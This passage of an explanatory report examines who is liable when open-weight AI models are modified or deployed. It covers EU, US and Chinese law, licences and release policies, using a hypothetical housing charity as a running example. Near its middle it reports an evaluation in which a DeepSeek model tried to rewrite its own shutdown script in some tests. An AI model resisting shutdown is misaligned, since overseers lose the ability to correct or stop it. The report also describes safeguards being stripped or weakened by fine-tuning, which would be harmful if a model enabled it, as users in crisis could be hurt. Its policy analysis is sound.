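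Changing a high-risk system can have a larger effect. A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A change of intended purpose also counts. If the charity bought a high-risk system whose assessment relied on a guard and then switched the guard off, the charity would probably become the system's provider and have to show that the altered system complies. The compute threshold wouldn't apply, because it concerns models.

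The seller would stop being the provider of that system, but it would have to help. Under the Digital Omnibus, this help includes sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A seller is exempt from this duty if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

The amended Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and those who supply its parts. It exempts people who publish free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. A developer whose model has millions of anonymous downloads probably could not sign an agreement with everyone who builds a high-risk system on it.

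### Compensation for injured people

The AI Act lets authorities fine organizations, but an injured tenant who wants compensation has to use other laws. One is Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that a defect in the product caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

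The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set their own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, alters an existing one or increases the risk.

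A supplier could therefore fine-tune a model with 1/22,000 of the computing power set as the AI Act's threshold and still be liable as a manufacturer. Fine-tuning that weakens refusals increases the risk, however little computing power it uses.

The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer developer, is liable for defects in the software. It is less clear whether the directive covers a company that gives its weights away but earns money from a hosted version of the same model. It is also uncertain whether the directive covers the charity, because supplying something free can still be a commercial activity, but advice from a non-profit may not be.

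The directive would often not help a tenant who received bad advice. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a tenant who stopped paying rent on the assistant's advice and lost her flat would have to sue under national law, usually for negligence. Under the directive, information is also not a product. In the *Krone* case (2021), under the older directive, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing wrong health advice was not a defective product. A chatbot is software that produces information, so courts will have to decide whether to treat an incorrect answer as defective software or as information.

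### The United States

The US has no general federal law that assigns responsibility for a modified model, though state laws cover parts of the problem. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It doesn't apply to a charity that runs a small model.

California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. Utah has a similar rule for breaches of its consumer protection laws. Texas bans making or deploying AI systems with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, but protects a defendant when another person uses the system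 for a prohibited purpose.

Most other claims depend on negligence. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm. US courts sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

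The charity's earlier figures show how this might work. The guard added $2,400 a month to its budget. In the charity's test, the guard prevented 16 harmful answers per 100 harmful messages, or about 96 a month on its traffic. Leaving out the guard would therefore look careless if the average harmful answer caused more than $25 of loss. But the guard also turned away about 1,800 more harmless messages a month. If each of those cost a tenant $5 in time and trouble, the break-even loss would rise to about $118 per harmful answer. Judges use the formula only as a guide, but a charity with figures like these could explain its decision to a judge.

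*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let his mother proceed with product liability claims about the app's design and with claims that Google was liable as a component maker. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case didn't produce a final ruling. US law generally holds a component's maker liable if the component itself is defective or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product. A developer that publishes weights and never hears from the charity has done much less than Google allegedly did.

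For bad advice, a Canadian decision is closer to the charity's situation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

### What licences permit and disclaim

The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute a model, including commercially, on the one condition that they keep the licence and copyright notice. ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Model License* (2026) lists these terms for DeepSeek-R1. The licence doesn't forbid harmful uses. The model is provided "as is", and the licence disclaims all warranties and liability, so a charity that found its model unsafe would have little claim against the developer.

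Apache 2.0 has similar disclaimers but requires anyone who redistributes changed files to say prominently that they changed them. The charity would learn from this notice that a supplier had altered the model, but not whether it had become less safe.

Other licences restrict how a model can be used. An older DeepSeek licence bans using the model to discriminate, harm minors or automate decisions that affect people's legal rights, according to ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Open Source License*. Anyone who redistributes the model must impose the same restrictions. Meta's policy for its Llama models forbids the unlicensed practice of professions such as law, so a housing charity should check where general advice ends and legal practice begins in its country. Since Llama 3.2, the policy has also forbidden deliberately removing safety measures.

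These terms are hard to enforce. Normally only the developer can sue for a breach, and it can't see what people do with their copies. The older DeepSeek licence gives DeepSeek the right to restrict use remotely, but that right doesn't give it the technical means to control a copy on someone else's computer. Use restrictions mainly influence organizations that read licences and have a reputation to lose, such as the charity.

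A disclaimer also binds only those who accept it. A tenant hasn't agreed to the model's licence, and the Product Liability Directive doesn't let a contract limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person.

### What developers do before release

A developer can't recall a published model, so its main decision is whether to publish. Tse and colleagues sort releases into three zones. A green-zone model is acceptable even with its safeguards removed, so the developer can publish it in full. For a yellow-zone model, the developer stages the release or limits access to approved users, and hosting platforms also take precautions. The developer suspends a red-zone release.

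Z.AI, which wrote the framework with Concordia AI, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Approved security partners tested the model first, then a wider group got access through an API. Z.AI released the weights once the safety evaluations were complete.

The framework is less clear about who should manage the risks afterwards. It says in one place that open-weight models shift risk management downstream to users and communities, and in another that the burden moves upstream to pre-training and outward to the wider ecosystem. Both can be true of different risks. A charity can't filter a model's training data, but it can phone a tenant who has received bad advice, which the developer can't do.

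DeepSeek published its own 12-page policy on 3 December 2026. The most detailed account of it is a Chinese news report, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). DeepSeek rates each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

| Level | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | Ordinary evaluation |
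| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier | Analysis against danger limits, strict safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No release unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin |

DeepSeek says that before it publishes any model's weights, it will test the model without the guardrails of its hosted service, because those guardrails don't come with the weights. It also says it will approve the hosted service and the open-weight release separately. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in an evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's guardrails and in 40% without them, which is how people who download the weights receive it.

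Under the policy, every release will also come with a model card covering intended uses, known limitations, test results and the reasons for publishing. The charity could use this information when choosing a model. The policy requires licences and terms of use to cover the four kinds of harm. DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions, so DeepSeek would need separate terms or a different licence.

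According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), DeepSeek had removed the policy from its website by 4 December. The Chinese news site worked from copies that other people had saved and gave no reason for the removal. Even if DeepSeek restores the policy, it is the company's own commitment, and DeepSeek records the safety margin for an L3 release internally. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

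China's national guidance calls for developers and open-source communities to share responsibility. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, recommends clearer rules on disclosing risks, prohibited uses and security obligations. China's binding 2023 measures on generative AI place more responsibility on whoever runs a service. An organization that offers a generative AI service to the public is responsible for its output as a producer of online content, even if another company trained the model.

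### Four arguments about who should answer

The first argument for holding developers responsible is that they can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back. They also know in advance that people will remove the safeguards, since thousands of modified models are already available. They have the best evidence about what their models can do, and only they can filter dangerous material from the training data. If they gain users and customers from a release while other people bear the harm, they have too little reason to be careful.

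California's legislature accepted much of this reasoning in 2024 when it passed SB 1047. The bill would have given developers of the largest models duties that extended to modified copies, unless the modifier had spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning. The governor vetoed it. Developers object that such duties make them responsible for strangers' crimes, and that only large companies could take the risk. Others might then stop publishing models, which would hurt charities that need to keep messages on their own server. The benefits of publishing go mostly to people other than the developer, so a developer that was liable for all the harm from misuse would publish too little.

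Modifiers are responsible because they made the change. They have both versions of the model and can compare them before passing the new one on. The developer can't test modifications that don't exist yet, and the deployer may not know that anything has changed. This argument is strongest against a company that sells its version. It is harder to apply when the modifier is anonymous or when, as with many derivatives, a chain of modifiers each made a small change. A modifier who weakened refusals by accident, using harmless data, is also less to blame than one who did it on purpose, although a test would have caught both.

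Making the deployer responsible places the duty on the only party that sees how the model is used. The deployer chooses the model, decides what it can do and hears the complaints. No developer can write a rule for every setting, as the tenant's question about a lock showed.

Deployers depend on information from others. Under EU law, however, a provider of an open-source model without systemic risk can be exempt from giving documentation to those who build on it, even though deployers need that information most for open models. A charity that deploys a model might receive detailed instructions with a closed model but only a short model card with an open one. The charity is also usually the poorest party, so making it solely responsible could leave injured people without compensation.

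Hosting platforms can act after a model is released. Hugging Face can label a model whose safeguards someone has removed, ask users to identify themselves, or delete the file. It can see thousands of derivatives at once, which no developer or charity can. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and doesn't remove it promptly, but it has no general duty to monitor what it stores.

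A model without refusals is usually not illegal in itself, and researchers use such models to test defences. A platform that was liable for every later misuse would probably delete useful models along with dangerous ones. The platform also can't control copies that people have downloaded or uploaded to another site.

### The charity disables its guard

Suppose the charity's administrator switches off the guard because it blocks 59 innocent people a day, and the assistant then writes a forged reference that a fraudster uses. The argument about deployers fits this case best, because the charity knew its users, made the decision and could have reversed it.

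The developer's release made the forgery possible, but so would the release of any other capable model. The developer would deserve part of the blame if its tests had shown that the model was unsafe without a guard and it had not disclosed this. If its model card had warned the charity, the charity would deserve more of the blame. Nobody changed the weights, so no modifier is involved, and the platform had no way of knowing.

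The charity can be responsible for switching off the guard without having been wrong to do so. Some of the 59 people were probably victims of violence who needed help, and only the charity could know this. It could defend changing the guard from blocking messages to alerting caseworkers, particularly if it had tested both settings and recorded its reasons. It would have no such defence if an administrator switched the guard off one evening and told nobody.

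### A supplier ships a weakened model

In this case, a company fine-tunes an open-weight model on housing law and sells it to the charity as a finished assistant. The training data is harmless, but the new version complies with dangerous requests that the original refused. A tenant in crisis asks the assistant about ending her life. It gives her instructions, and she is injured.

The supplier is the clearest party to hold responsible here, because it made the change, could have tested it and earned money from it. It is the provider of the AI system it sold, though not of a general-purpose model, because its fine-tuning used so little compute. If it sold the system after 9 December 2026, it would also be the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. The tenant could then claim against it without proving carelessness, provided a court treated the answer as a defect in the software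 rather than as mere information.

The charity's share of responsibility depends on what it could have found out. Its 200-message test would have clearly shown a fall from 78 refusals in 100 to 40, so skipping the test would be hard to excuse. A fall from 78 to 75 could be due to chance, and a small organization can't run the thousands of prompts needed to rule that out. The developer bears little responsibility if the original model refused reliably, but it should still have warned that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, a known risk that a small supplier may not have heard of.

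Only people can claim compensation under the directive, so the charity would have to recover its own losses through its contract with the supplier. That contract should require safety test results from before and after the fine-tuning, and notice of every change. A supplier that refuses to provide the results may not have run the tests. The platform matters only if the supplier published the model there, in which case the platform could help every later customer by requiring the same tests.

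### A stranger misuses the weights

Suppose a stranger downloads the same model that the charity uses, removes its refusals and uses it to trick tenants into paying deposits for flats that don't exist. The stranger has committed fraud and is responsible for it. The charity isn't responsible, because its copy played no part in the crime. If the police can't find the stranger, holding the deployer responsible doesn't help anyone, because he is both the modifier and the deployer.

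The argument about developers matters most here. One way to judge the developer's contribution is to compare the risk with and without its release:

added risk = P(harm with the release) − P(harm without it)

A scammer could already write convincing advertisements with dozens of other models, so releasing one more may make almost no difference. But if the new model could do something dangerous that no earlier open model could, such as breaking into well-defended networks, releasing it could make a large difference. The developer would then have made an irreversible choice with foreseeable consequences, and a third party's crime would be a much weaker excuse.

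DeepSeek's levels apply a similar comparison before release, since a model below the strongest existing open-weight model gets only ordinary evaluation. However, if one careless company publishes a dangerous model, it raises the baseline for everyone else, and a model that would have been L2 becomes L1. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up across releases. Ten releases that each add two percentage points of risk would together add twenty, even though each looked acceptable compared only with the model before it. A fixed limit on any open model's capabilities would avoid this. Both frameworks include such limits, but DeepSeek's policy doesn't require the analysis for L1 models.

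The platform can delete the stranger's modified copy if he shared it, but not the copy on his own computer. Deleting the shared copy would make a scam slightly harder for others who lack his skills. The site that advertises the fake flats and the bank that handles the deposits can probably do more to stop him than anyone who supplied the model.
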